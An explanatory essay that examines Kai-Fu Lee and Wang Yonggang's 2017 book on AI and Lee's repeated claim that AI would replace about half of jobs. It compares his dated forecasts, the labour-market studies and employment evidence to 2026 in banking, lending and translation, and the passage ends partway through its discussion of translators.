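# The forecasts about jobs and industries in Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Yonggang's 人工智能 (2017), and how they have fared

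## The book and its rule for which jobs AI would replace

*人工智能* (*Artificial Intelligence*) is a popular Chinese-language book by Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Yonggang, published in May 2017, about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and how it will change work, business and daily life. Lee and Wang predicted that AI would replace about half of the jobs people then held. They gave readers a quick test for identifying those jobs, based on how long a person doing the job has to think before making a decision. Lee made much the same forecast in speeches and newspaper columns around that time, usually with a longer list of occupations and sometimes with different dates.

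Lee, a computer scientist born in Taipei in 1961, wrote his doctoral thesis on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University. He became the first director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009. He then founded Sinovation Ventures (创新工场), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. Wang is a former Google software engineer.

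Lee and Wang wrote for general readers. A bookseller's description of *人工智能* (2017) on Goodreads covers self-driving cars and software that translates, writes and paints. The Taiwanese edition, Lee's *人工智慧來了* (2017), whose title means roughly "AI is here", came out on 28 April and topped the weekly business list at the bookshop chain Eslite. Lee also had a large social media following, which the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Newsletter No. 536* put at 50 million when he later lectured there.

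The book was well timed. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in May 2017, the month the book came out, a newer version beat China's Ke Jie 3–0. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), an article in the journal 科技导报, recounts the match against Ke and gives examples of news-writing software at the internet company Tencent and at a Guangdong newspaper. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, had published a rival book on AI in April. The blurb for the mainland edition of Lee and Wang's *人工智能* (2017) opens with AI's inclusion in the government's annual work report.

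AlphaGo is based on deep learning, in which engineers feed huge numbers of examples to a very large network of simple computing units and adjust it until it gives the right answer on new ones. In 创新工场's *人工智能时代的科学家创业* (2017), the transcript of a speech in Beijing on 27 April 2017, Lee compared deep learning to a super Excel sheet that can identify the next face after being given a great many faces, or predict what a shopper wants from a great many purchases. He said Chinese internet firms were already using their data this way, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, the ride-hailing company Didi and the delivery company Meituan.

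By 2017 deep learning could match or beat people at recognising faces and speech, and at some other narrow sorting and prediction tasks. But it needed a lot of data, and a system trained for one field was no use in another. Early versions could also perform badly. In a speech to engineering graduates at Columbia University on 15 May, *李开复哥大毕业演讲* (2017), Lee admitted that three companies in the Sinovation portfolio had done poorly at first: one made people's selfies uglier, one lost millions on bad loans, and one mistook Lee for a talk-show host.

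Lee had a large financial interest in the forecast. He told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2017 that half of the $1.3 billion Sinovation (创新工场) had invested since 2009 had gone into AI (Klein, *The Full Impact of AI May Still Be Unclear*, 2017). Its latest deal at the time was a $20.6 million stake in a chatbot company. By Sinovation's account, six companies in its portfolio passed a valuation of $1 billion during 2017. This interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, and an investor can see figures, such as loan default rates, that an outside commentator cannot. But most of Lee's examples of AI beating people came from companies he had backed, which are not a fair sample of how AI was doing in ordinary workplaces.

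### The five-second rule

The *China Daily* reporter Xing Yi brought the rule to English readers in *Shaping a smart world* (2017). Xing wrote that Lee and Wang predicted AI would soon replace about half of existing jobs, the ones that require "less than five seconds of thinking". The five seconds are best read as the time for each decision within a job. On this reading, AI is likely to replace a person who can usually settle each question that comes up in less than about five seconds of thought.

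Lee didn't mention the five-second figure in the Beijing speech, but did give a reason why machines replace people that partly explains it. Lee argued that a machine takes over once it has enough data to make a decision aimed at one "objective function" and makes it better than a person would. An objective function is a single measure of success, such as the share of loans that borrowers repay. Lee added that most work is like this.

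Quick decisions tend to fit that description. Someone who decides in two seconds is mostly recognising a kind of case they have met many times before, and deep learning is good at that kind of recognition. Quick decisions are also made often, so they produce many examples for a machine to learn from. The five-second limit is therefore best taken as a rough stand-in for the condition that matters, which is having lots of data and one clear goal.

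In *人工智能领域,中国有优势* (2016), a column in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, Lee used the example of a guard at the entrance to an office building. The guard's job falls under the rule. Looking at a visitor's face and deciding whether to let the person in takes a second or two, well inside the limit. The goal is clear (admit the right people and stop the others), and there are plenty of examples to learn from. Lee wrote that face-recognition systems had learned from more than a hundred million faces and were, in some settings, 20 times more accurate than the human eye. He thought the same technology might replace front-desk staff and even border officers, and told the MIT audience that software from Face++, a company Sinovation had invested in, could eliminate "tens of thousands" of front-desk and security jobs.

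Checking faces is only one of a guard's tasks. Guards also deal with drunk people at the door and fire alarms at night, so a building can use cameras for all its face-checking and still employ a guard. Lee inferred that a machine may replace a worker because it can do one task better. Whether that follows depends on what else the job involves, which the five-second rule provides no way to measure.

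Now take a manager deciding whether to close a factory. Managers were among the people whose work Lee, in the Beijing speech, placed beyond AI for the time being. The decision takes weeks, so the job is outside the rule. It also fails the underlying condition. Few past closures resemble this one closely enough to learn from, and the manager has to trade off costs against the workforce and the customers with no single measure to settle the matter. Doing it well takes some knowledge of law, engineering and local politics all at once. (The same manager probably also approves expense claims at a few seconds apiece. AI could take that task without touching the rest.)

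Doctors are harder to place, and the rule doesn't fully explain Lee's forecasts about them. Diagnosing a cancer usually takes much more than five seconds, but Lee expected machines to do it better than doctors because hospitals have the data. Lee showed the Beijing audience a chart that marked jobs red if machines would certainly replace them, green if machines would change them, and yellow if they were safe for now. Doctors were green. Lee said a machine would one day make the better diagnosis and the doctor would become its human face, comforting patients and so helping them to recover. Less than three weeks later, at Columbia, Lee predicted that AI would replace "many reporters, doctors, and teachers", but said later in the same speech that caring "doctors of love" would come to outnumber today's doctors.

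### The occupations Lee named

Lee's best-known list names about ten occupations that he said AI would replace within a decade. It appeared in *This is why China has the edge in Artificial Intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article from January 2017, four months before the book. Lee gave other lists before and after, including one in a late-2017 *Financial Times* column, *China and America must shape the high-tech future together*.

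| Where and when | What Lee named |
|---|---|
| *Global Times*, December 2016 (Lee) | assistants, translators, security guards |
| World Economic Forum, January 2017 (Lee) | translators, editors, assistants, stock traders and other securities staff, drivers, salespeople, customer service staff, accountants, nannies |
| The book, May 2017 (as Xing reported it) | fields, not occupations: driving, finance, machine translation, computer-aided clinical diagnosis |
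| Columbia University, May 2017 (Lee) | traders, bankers, accountants, research analysts, insurance brokers; most factory workers, assistants, advisers and middlemen; many reporters, doctors and teachers |
| *Financial Times*, late 2017 (Lee) | most telemarketing, customer service, clerical work, accountancy and financial analysis |

Only the third row comes from the book. Xing described the four fields in that row as the most promising for AI, and they overlap with the January list on drivers, translators, traders and accountants. The editors, assistants, salespeople, customer service staff and nannies come from Lee's article.

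Of the jobs on the lists, customer service fits the rule well, since most callers ask one of a few hundred questions and the answer comes quickly. Translation and accounting fit less well. A hard sentence or a messy set of books can take an hour, so Lee's case for including these jobs has to rest on the amount of data rather than the speed of the work.

Nannies don't seem to belong at all. A nanny makes plenty of quick decisions, but few of them leave any data, and the work is physical and requires affection. Lee wrote in the same January article that AI would pay off in business "rather than homes", and in April he listed loving companionship among the services machines could not replace. The January article also predicted that AI would replace more than half of its readers' jobs, then a few paragraphs later advised them to treat AI as a tool for assisting people, not replacing them.

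### What the authors thought AI could not do

Lee and Wang devoted a chapter to what AI, in Xing's words, "cannot possibly achieve". Xing lists logical deduction and abstraction across different fields, imagination, aesthetic evaluation, human emotions and self-consciousness. Lee explained the reasons more clearly elsewhere.

On reasoning across fields, Lee said in Beijing that an AI system knows only the field whose data it has learned from, while a person can carry an idea from one field to another. On imagination, he told the Columbia graduates that "AI is great at optimizing, but AI cannot invent something new." On art, he told Quartz in 2017 that it would be very hard for AI to make real art, because it is objective, rational and works from data, and he suggested that more people might study the humanities. On emotion, AlphaGo could beat the world champion without enjoying the game or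 wanting to hug anyone afterwards.

Lee was least settled about self-consciousness. In April he said that nobody yet knew about machine consciousness and feeling. In May he told the Columbia audience that AI programs had neither. In June, Zhang Zhiying (2017) reported for the Chinese news site Huanqiu that Lee thought self-aware machines, if they ever came, were hundreds of years away, which is a weaker claim than "cannot possibly".

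The argument about separate fields was a fair description of the systems of 2017, but it was no reason to think that later systems would have the same limit. The argument about art was weak even in 2017, because human painters also learn from other people's paintings, and people may find a picture beautiful however it was made. Lee has since conceded more to AI. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports that at the launch of a new book in August 2026, Lee said AI would outperform people in every field that involves data, and that people's value would lie increasingly in intuition, emotional connection and dealing with one another.

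Lee and Wang wrote that at least half of people should find new positions working with machines, and that unemployment "won't be as serious as many have been worried". According to Xing, Lee's own answer to whether AI would put more people out of work was "Yes, inevitably". Both statements can be true if people lose one job and later find another, but they create rather different expectations.

Lee expected two kinds of new job, one of which was existing work done with AI as a tool. In an invented example he gave the Columbia graduates, a doctor who can save 70 out of 100 cancer patients and an early AI tool that can save 60 might together save 80, because each catches cases the other misses. When the tool improves to 80, the pair might reach 90. The argument holds only if the doctor keeps catching cases the tool misses, and Lee gave no reason why that would continue as the tool improves.

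Other people would move into work that depends on human warmth, as tour guides, concierges, bartenders, sushi chefs or companions for old people. Lee told the graduates that this would solve the employment problem, but he didn't estimate how many such jobs customers would pay for. Some of the roles were for volunteers in orphanages and retirement homes, which may well give people a purpose but are unpaid.

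### Three stages, and the order of industries

The rule gives no dates. For those, and for the order in which industries would change, the best guide is the plan that Lee set out in the Beijing speech, with three stages that would take roughly five, ten and fifteen years:

1. **To about 2022: data that already exists.** Internet companies were using theirs already, and finance and medicine would follow. Sinovation had a stake in a lender that used customer data to make small loans.
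2. **To about 2027: data that nobody had collected before.** Cameras and other sensors would bring the physical world online. Lee's example was Face++, which according to the 创新工场 transcript had gathered 50 billion images of faces and could pick out any of 3 million people.
3. **To about 2032: machines that move.** Robots would spread from factories to commercial premises and then to homes, and cars would climb through the levels of automation until they needed no driver.

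The order follows from Lee's view, stated earlier in the *Global Times* column, that AI would spread first where there was the most data and where it could create value soonest. He singled out banks, insurers and securities firms. On this timeline, loan officers would be affected years before security guards, and security guards years before taxi drivers.

Lee later recast the plan as four "waves" of AI. CUHK dated their beginnings to 1998 (internet companies), 2004 (other businesses), 2011 (machines that see and hear) and 2015 (machines that move). The order is about the same, but the dates now mark when each wave began, so they don't show when the jobs were supposed to disappear.

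The April dates also conflict with Lee's other statements. In January Lee listed drivers and nannies among the jobs that AI would replace within ten years. At Columbia in May, he said that within ten years AI would drive more safely than people and take over the cooking, washing and cleaning at home. The forecasts about drivers and housework are therefore due in 2027 according to those statements, but in about 2032 according to the Beijing plan.

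## The claim that half of jobs would be replaced

Lee repeated the half-of-jobs claim at least a dozen times between January 2017 and January 2019, in different versions. The share fell from more than 50% to about 40%, and the deadline moved from ten years to fifteen. Most importantly, Lee sometimes counted jobs that AI would replace and sometimes jobs, or parts of jobs, that AI would be able to do.

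Most of the 2017 versions of the claim are bold. In the January article for the World Economic Forum, Lee wrote that AI would replace more than half of the world's jobs in the next decade. That spring Lee told CNBC much the same, according to KFI AM 640's *The Machines Will Take Nearly 50% Our Jobs Over Next Ten Years* (2017). The book seems to have been vaguer. Xing reported its deadline as "the near future", so the ten-year deadline comes from Lee's articles and interviews rather than from *人工智能*. Lee gave the ten-year deadline again to Quartz, this time for half of all occupations, and in a *Washington Post* column that October. The column, which 创新工场 reprinted, begins, "In the next decade, roughly half of all jobs will disappear."

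Two weeks later, by Klein's account, Lee made a different claim at the MIT conference, that AI could do 50% of current job *tasks* in ten to fifteen years. Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs Sooner* reported that he was back on CNBC on 13 November, predicting that AI would replace half of all human jobs within a decade.

Lee was more careful in 2018. His essay that Sinovation Ventures posted that February is again about tasks. He wrote in Quartz that AI would "theoretically" be able to replace 40% to 50% of American jobs within 15 years, but that the actual losses might lag by another decade. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said about half of the world's jobs were "in danger" but called it "debatable" whether they would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years.

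The clearest correction came on American television in January 2019. In the CBS News transcript, *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, Lee first says that automation will displace about 40% of the world's jobs in 15 years. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, repeats the figure as a question, Lee answers, "I would say displaceable."

| Where and when | Share | Deadline | What Lee counted |
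|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, January 2017 (Lee) | over 50% | 10 years (2027) | the world's jobs, replaced |
| The book, May 2017 (as Xing reported it) | about 50% | "near future" | jobs people then held, replaced |
| Interview, 2017 (Quartz) | 50% | 10 years (2027) | occupations, automated |
| *Washington Post*, October 2017 (创新工场) | roughly half | 10 years (2027) | all jobs, gone |
| MIT, 1 November 2017 (Klein) | 50% | 10 to 15 years (2027 to 2032) | job tasks that AI can do |
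| CNBC, 13 November 2017 (Futurism) | half | 10 years (2027) | all human jobs, taken over |
| Article, 2018 (Quartz) | 40% to 50% | 15 years (2033) | US jobs that AI could in theory replace |
| CBS, January 2019 (CBS News) | about 40% | 15 years (2034) | the world's jobs, "displaceable" |

The press tended to drop the qualification. In *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, Reisinger (2019) wrote in *Fortune* that Lee believed robots would replace 40% of the world's jobs, omitting the word "displaceable". But reporters were not solely to blame, because Lee had made the unqualified claim himself in print more than once.

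### Half the tasks or half the jobs

If ten people process insurance claims in an office and AI learns to do half of each person's tasks, the forecast Lee gave at MIT has come true for that office. How many of the ten keep their jobs depends on factors not included in the forecast.

If the amount of work is fixed and the manager can regroup the leftover tasks, five people can do them all and the other five lose their jobs, so in this case half the tasks does mean half the jobs. But the leftover tasks may be hard to separate from the ones AI has taken over, perhaps because whoever phones the claimant has to know the file. Then all ten may stay and spend longer on each claim. Cheaper processing may also bring in more business. The office would need eight people if claims rose by 60%, and it would have to hire if they more than doubled. Or the manager may sack nobody and stop filling vacancies.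 If one person leaves each year, the office is down to five people in five years, and the people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired.

So "AI can do 50% of tasks" is compatible with five lost jobs, with none, or with a bigger office. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu stress the second possibility in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. "AI can automate a task inside a job without automating the entire job," they write, in a passage that appears in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. Most jobs, on their view, are bundles of tasks that one person has to perform together. (Reading a scan is a task, and radiology is a job.)

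Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, puts more weight on demand. According to 第一财经's 2026 commentary *AI就业末日为何不会到来* ("Why the AI jobs apocalypse won't come"), Imas thinks customers will buy a lot more programming, legal research and security monitoring if the price falls. A lower price would not make companies run payroll more often. If that is right, automating half of a payroll clerk's tasks threatens the clerk's job much more than automating half of a programmer's tasks threatens the programmer's.

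Jobs may still disappear. An employer who can't separate one task from the rest of a job may be able to redesign the whole business so that nobody needs to do the job, an argument Lee developed in 2018.

### How Lee and others arrived at their numbers

Before Lee, two Oxford researchers had also arrived at a figure of about half. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Lee described their method in *Inteligência artificial* (2019), the Brazilian edition of his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts to judge how likely it was that machines could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to another 632, based on how much each occupation involved tasks machines were bad at.

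The 47% is an estimate of what machines could technically do, not a forecast of job losses, as Lee himself pointed out. Frey and Osborne gave no firm date, writing of an unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two. Yet people often cited the study in support of a ten-year forecast. Lee's own firm, 创新工场, did so in the Chinese introduction it attached to his *Washington Post* column, which said the Oxford study had found that robots would replace nearly half of American jobs within ten years. That is wrong about both the date and what the researchers measured.

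Three years later Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the share at 9%. They objected to treating every job in an occupation as wholly replaceable or wholly safe. An accountant checks forms for inconsistencies, which software can do, but also meets new clients and explains decisions to them. Arntz and colleagues broke each job into its activities and counted it as high-risk only if machines could do at least 70% of them. By that measure the share was 9% in the United States, 6% in South Korea and 12% in Austria. In early 2017 the consultancy PwC used the same task-based approach with a slightly different algorithm and got 38% for the United States by the early 2030s. The fourfold difference is a good reason to distrust the precision of all these figures.

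The McKinsey Global Institute's results are the most useful for interpreting Lee's claims because they cover both tasks and occupations. According to Quartz, McKinsey looked at 830 occupations and expected only 5% of them ever to become fully automatable. It also estimated that existing technology could automate about half of the world's work tasks. Lee, who had helped the institute with its research on China, gives the figures as 51.2% for China and 45.8% for the United States. His MIT statement about tasks is close to McKinsey's estimate, but his January 2017 statement about jobs is far from its figure for occupations.

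Lee made his own calculation in *AI Superpowers*. He started with PwC's 38%, added about 10% for a kind of job loss he thought economists had missed, and concluded that in ten to twenty years it would be technically possible to automate 40% to 50% of American jobs.

He preferred the high estimate because the OECD and PwC studies had both reused the experts' 2013 guesses about what machines would be able to do, and machines had since improved faster than the experts expected. In ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify objects in photographs, the winning error rate in 2012 was about 16%. By 2017 almost every team was below 5%, roughly the human error rate. This is a fair criticism, and AI's progress since then has made it look stronger.

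The extra 10% reflects a more original idea. Workers can lose their jobs to a new kind of company even if no machine can do what they did. Software in 2018 couldn't do most of a news editor's tasks, for example, and the founders of Toutiao, a Chinese news app, never tried to build a machine that could. They built an app that chose stories by algorithm and employed no editors. If such companies take customers from older ones, editors at the older companies lose their jobs. Task-by-task studies almost inevitably miss this, and someone who funds start-ups is well placed to notice it.

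Lee's 10% figure is much weaker than his idea that new companies would upend industries, because he gave no method for it. Adding it to PwC's 38% also assumes that the two groups of jobs don't overlap, but the industries he expected to be upended (fast food, financial services, security, even radiology) must employ plenty of people whose jobs PwC had already counted. The economist Preston McAfee, who had worked at Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, complained that Lee defended his propositions mainly with anecdotes, and doubted the one about Toutiao. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, he recalled that the American news site Techmeme had also begun with an algorithm, which promoted clickbait until the site brought in human editors. More broadly, he objected that there is no apparent end to what people want done, so what matters is whether AI raises or lowers the skill that work requires.

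Lee stressed that 40% to 50% was not a forecast of unemployment. He thought regulation and inertia would slow employers down and new jobs would make up for some of the old ones, so the net loss might be 20% to 25%, or only 10% to 20%. Those losses would still be large, but they are half or less of the figure that made the headlines. The calculation came out more than a year after Lee first published the claim, so it is better read as a later defence of the number.

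### Employment up to December 2026

The January 2017 version of the claim reaches its deadline next month. More than three billion people have jobs, so for the claim to come true AI would need to have replaced more than 1.5 billion of them, and it has replaced nowhere near that many.

Economy-wide American figures show little effect of AI on employment. 第一财经 cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that found no significant change in total employment from firms' adoption of AI, and a 2026 Yale Budget Lab report that found the labour market broadly stable. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. The survey is the weakest evidence of the three, because a firm may not know how many people it would have hired without AI.

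The one notable exception in 第一财经's account is a finding by Stanford University researchers that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 16% in the occupations where AI is most involved. Entry-level jobs had increased in occupations that AI assists or does not affect. A fall of 16% is large, but it applies to one age group in one set of occupations. The pattern looks most like offices no longer filling vacancies. If that is how AI replaces people, the effect will be slow to show up in total employment, and graduates will notice it first.

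The evidence for China is thinner. Lee wrote in 2018 that there were few good studies of the Chinese market and that he was extrapolating from American ones. Forecasters disagreed even about whether AI would increase or reduce employment there. Sixth Tone's *Will an AI Revolution Help or Hurt China’s Labor Market?* reports that on the day Lee published a commentary predicting that China and India would struggle to cope with AI, PwC suggested that it could create nearly 100 million new jobs in China over two decades.

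Chinese commentators still rely on foreign evidence. 杨 (2026), in *AI替代人类，还有多长的路要走？*, argues that replacement is far off but that people already fear it, citing American protests against data centres as an example. The employment findings in 第一财经's commentary are also all American. They can't show what has happened in China, where lower wages mean that replacing a worker with a machine saves an employer less. Raw Chinese job totals wouldn't show it either, because the working-age population is shrinking.

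### Lee's later verdicts

Lee stood by his prediction of 50% by 2027 at a *Fortune* conference in Hong Kong in March 2024. When the magazine's editor asked whether it still held, he replied, "It's actually uncannily accurate" (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). He explained that people had called him too aggressive until generative AI came out, and that now "everybody's on the bandwagon". This is evidence that opinion about the pace of AI had moved towards his, but not evidence of how many jobs AI had replaced by 2024.

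*Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that when Lee was asked about his 2019 forecast on 2 December 2026, he called 40% "a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents had developed faster than he predicted. His new estimate is above 40%, but it may be no higher than the 50% he began with.

There is a decent case for him if the claim is about what AI can do. Unlike the narrow systems of 2017, a single language model can now translate, write programs, draft reports and answer customers. Generative AI has also spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review. The MIT version, half of job tasks by 2032 at the latest, looks quite likely to come true. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, expects slower progress. He thinks AI will be able to do work that takes up about 25% of people's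 working hours in the next decade, and according to 第一财经, he thinks this won't eliminate 25% of jobs.

Lee has also changed his mind about which work is at risk. In the charts in *AI Superpowers*, he placed creative and strategic work among the safest. In December 2026 he told *Fortune* that AI most threatened "left brain things", and Ganglani lists analysis, brainstorming and strategy among them. Four months earlier he had told reporters that there were still plenty of openings in physical work because robots lag well behind AI models (reported in Beijing Daily). If 40% turns out to be too low, that will be partly because AI has replaced jobs that Lee once thought were safe.

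He didn't give a new deadline or say whether the larger number meant jobs AI could do or jobs it would replace. The press again reported it as jobs that AI would replace. *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) does so, although it adds that mass job losses have yet to appear on any meaningful scale in the United States.

Lee's best defence against the employment figures is that the losses will come later. In 2018 he allowed for a lag of up to a decade, which would put the actual losses as late as 2043. Some delay is reasonable to expect, since 第一财经 notes that many occupations died out in recessions rather than when the technology that made them obsolete arrived. A downturn could therefore bring losses that didn't show up in good years. But a lag that long makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong, and employment figures can't test a claim about "displaceable"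 jobs at all.

The ten-year version lacks that protection and is going to miss by a wide margin. A fifteen-year version about actual job losses could be checked in 2032, and the McKinsey Global Institute's projections from September 2026 give some idea of its chances. As Ganglani reports them, AI and automation may force about 11 million American workers, or roughly 7% of the workforce, to move to a different line of work by 2035. McKinsey expects the economy to lose about 36 million jobs over the period and to create about 41 million. Even the gross loss by 2035, three years after Lee's date, is less than a quarter of current employment. Many displaced workers could still have a miserable decade, since McKinsey found that only about one in seven would have a smooth path to a new job.

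## Office work and finance

Lee expected AI to transform finance before most other office industries. According to Xing, the book listed "smart finance" as a promising field, but the ten-year timeline comes from Lee's Columbia speech, published as *An Engineer's Guide to the Artificial Intelligence Galaxy* (2017). Lee said, "In the next 10 years, all financial companies will be turned upside-down." He expected AI to replace traders, bankers, accountants and research analysts.

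Lee had gone further on a Beijing panel less than three weeks earlier. In the transcript, 活动家's *GMIC2017大会嘉宾演讲* (2017), he says that Wall Street's traders have already disappeared and that portfolio managers, credit checkers, risk staff and insurance workers will follow. That June, in his *New York Times* column *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, he added bank tellers, customer service staff and paralegals, but said only that software would replace them "gradually". The Columbia version has the firmest deadline, May 2027.

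### Why a loan is easy for AI to decide

On the Beijing panel, Lee called finance a numbers game that people had invented. Its records are already digital, whereas medical records are kept behind each hospital's firewall. Financial data also include the outcome to be predicted, such as whether a share price fell or a borrower repaid. Lee told Bloomberg, in an article that Insurance Journal (2017) carried, that his firm was starting with fields whose data were "accurately and objectively labeled". Banks and insurers had years of such data on every customer.

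Lee's usual example was a loan. Suppose a lender offers 1,000 yuan for a month and charges a fee of 100 yuan. If the borrower disappears, the lender loses 1,000 yuan, so the loan is worth making when the chance of default is below one in eleven, or about 9%. The software only has to estimate that chance for each applicant, which it learns to do from past loans with known outcomes. SmartFinance, a lender that Sinovation had invested in, used as many as 1,200 pieces of information from its phone app. Li (2018), in *AI and Finance*, described credit models with more than 10,000 variables, compared with 20 or 30 in older ones. No loan officer could weigh that many, and the lender can check the software's estimates against actual repayments within a month or so.

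Mistakes in lending also do fairly little harm. Lee pointed out that a lender can learn from loans that go bad, while the developer of a driverless car can't collect data by letting it hit people.

But a small, short loan is close to the best case for SmartFinance's technology. A bank that lends to a factory for ten years has few similar loans to learn from and may wait most of the decade to find out whether the loan will be repaid. Quartz wrote that the technology would be easy to apply to other loans and financial decisions, which is much more believable for a car loan than for a factory loan.

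The SmartFinance example is also weaker evidence about jobs than it looks. Lee said the company would make almost 30 million loans in 2017. A loan officer who approved ten a day would approve about 2,500 a year, so the same work would take some 12,000 officers. But SmartFinance hadn't laid off that many people. As Quartz noted, it could never have reached that scale by hiring, so most of those loans would probably not have been made without the software.

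Regulation then became an obstacle. SmartFinance made payday loans, and KrASIA's *Here is the complete story behind cash loan* reported that payday lenders used "artificial intelligence" and "smart finance" as more respectable names for their business. Chinese regulators issued a circular on 1 December 2017, which Han Kun Law Offices' *New Cash Loan Rules Issued, a Deathblow to the Industry?* described as a heavy blow to predatory lending. Caixin Global's *Beware of the Fintech Roller Coaster* (2017) listed a ban on banks outsourcing credit review and risk control among the circular's measures. Banks could still use AI, but they couldn't leave the whole decision to a start-up, however well its software predicted defaults.

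### The evidence from Lee's own money

Lee told the Columbia graduates that his investment algorithm had returned "8 times more than my private banker" the year before, and joked that he would go home and fire the banker. Quartz reported that he was testing three systems. One traded currencies, one looked for arbitrage (buying something in one market to sell for more in another), and one chose its own portfolio.

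This is weak evidence about an industry. "Eight times" could mean 8% against 1%, and an ordinary fund tracking the S&P 500 index of American shares returned about 12% in 2016. Lee didn't say how much risk the algorithms took, and a riskier strategy will often look good for a few years. Investors whose algorithms lost money are also less likely to mention it in a speech. Even if Lee's returns were real and he could repeat them, not everyone could, since arbitrage profits shrink as more traders chase them.

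Lee's claim that the lender had a much lower default rate than human loan officers is more relevant, but people who borrow through an app may differ from people who apply at a branch. A fair test needs the same borrowers, and Lee described no such comparison. Liu made one in a study of loan officers at a lender that assigned borrowers to them at random. Liu could see all the recorded data that the officers saw, trained a model on some of the loans, and used the rest to compare the model's decisions with the officers'.

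### What has happened to bank jobs

Banks are now cutting jobs and citing AI. The largest recent example is Barclays, which announced in October 2026 that it would cut about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce, including 1,000 that had already gone. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the chief executive described the strategy as using "AI at scale".

About 60% of the Barclays restructuring concerns support functions, including software developers, whom the bank says AI has made more productive. Better technology for customers has cut call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, and staffing changes have cut employees per branch by about 10%. These figures come from Mawson (2026), *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*, whose headline suggests that the bank credits AI with only a small part of the saving. Some of the 5,000 jobs would surely have gone anyway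 as customers moved from branches to phones, so 5,000 is best read as an upper limit on AI's effect.

Other banks have made similar statements. *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026) describes Standard Chartered's plans for sweeping cuts. *Bankerna varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon has said AI will eliminate jobs and Citigroup's Jane Fraser has said banks will no longer need some roles, while the consultancy Accenture thinks AI could help banks grow instead. Across the American economy, employers had cited AI in 21% of announced job cuts by September 2026, more than any other reason, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reported by Cameron. These figures rely on the reasons employers give, and a company that wants to cut costs would rather tell investors it is adopting AI than that it hired too many people.

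American occupational counts show the scale better, although they predate the latest AI agents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.4 million accountants and auditors in 2016 and nearly 1.6 million in 2024, so the profession was still growing more than halfway through Lee's decade. The number of bank tellers fell from about 500,000 in 2016 to around 350,000 by 2023. That decline began years before chatbots could answer customers properly, and cash machines, online banking and branch closures explain most of it.

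Goldman Sachs had about 600 people trading shares at its New York headquarters in 2000 and only two by early 2017. Lee was nearly right that such traders had disappeared, at least on that desk. But the electronic trading that replaced them mostly followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, so their disappearance is little evidence of what deep learning would do to the analysts and fund managers who remained.

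Those people now use AI mainly as an assistant. In China, Zhang Xiaoyan and colleagues' *AI 财富管理服务现状与趋势研究* (2025), a survey by Tsinghua University and the research arm of the financial technology company Ant Group, found that professional investors commonly used AI tools but had not integrated them deeply into their work. They wanted AI to take over finding data, drafting reports and writing up meetings. More than 40% of individual investors had started using AI tools, though about half had not.

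Automation is further along in lending, at least for small loans. Chen, Cheng and colleagues' *The Value of Man in AI Man* describes a company that uses an AI model to process every small-business loan application, though loan officers still take part in the decision. Debt collection has been harder to automate, because AI callers are worse than people at handling complicated cases and getting late borrowers to promise to pay.

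Most banks have not rebuilt their operations around AI. Boston Consulting Group's *2025年零售银行业报告* (2025) found that most retail banks were still piloting it in separate parts of the business, and very few could show real savings or extra revenue. The consultancy sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate how well adoption is going.

It is very unlikely that all financial companies will have been turned upside down by May 2027. Lee also told Quartz that large banks had the wrong "DNA" and that small start-ups would outmanoeuvre them. In 2026, however, the large banks are the ones deploying AI and cutting jobs. Quartz had noted a reason this might happen in 2017, when it reported that JPMorgan was spending 9% of its revenue on technology. DigFin's *Finance will feel Kai-Fu Lee’s pivot to genAI applications* reports that Lee later took the Chinese model DeepSeek, and Chinese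 investment funds' use of AI, as signs of bigger changes to come. He may well be right, but the upheaval would then come later than he first expected.

### Translators, customer service agents and reporters

Of the occupations on Lee's list, translation is the clearest case of AI reducing demand for workers. In 2025 Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the Oxford estimate, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets across the United States. They found that translator employment had grown more slowly where people used Google Translate more, and estimated that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created nationally between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Comparing local markets helps to separate the effect of machine translation from national trends such as a recession.

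The 28,000 are jobs that were never created in an occupation that was still growing, and nearly all of the period came before ChatGPT. Pay may have suffered more since then. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, more than a third of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and over 40% said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work were probably more likely to respond, so the true shares may be lower. Many translators are still employed but earn less, because they now correct machine drafts for less than they would charge to translate the text themselves.

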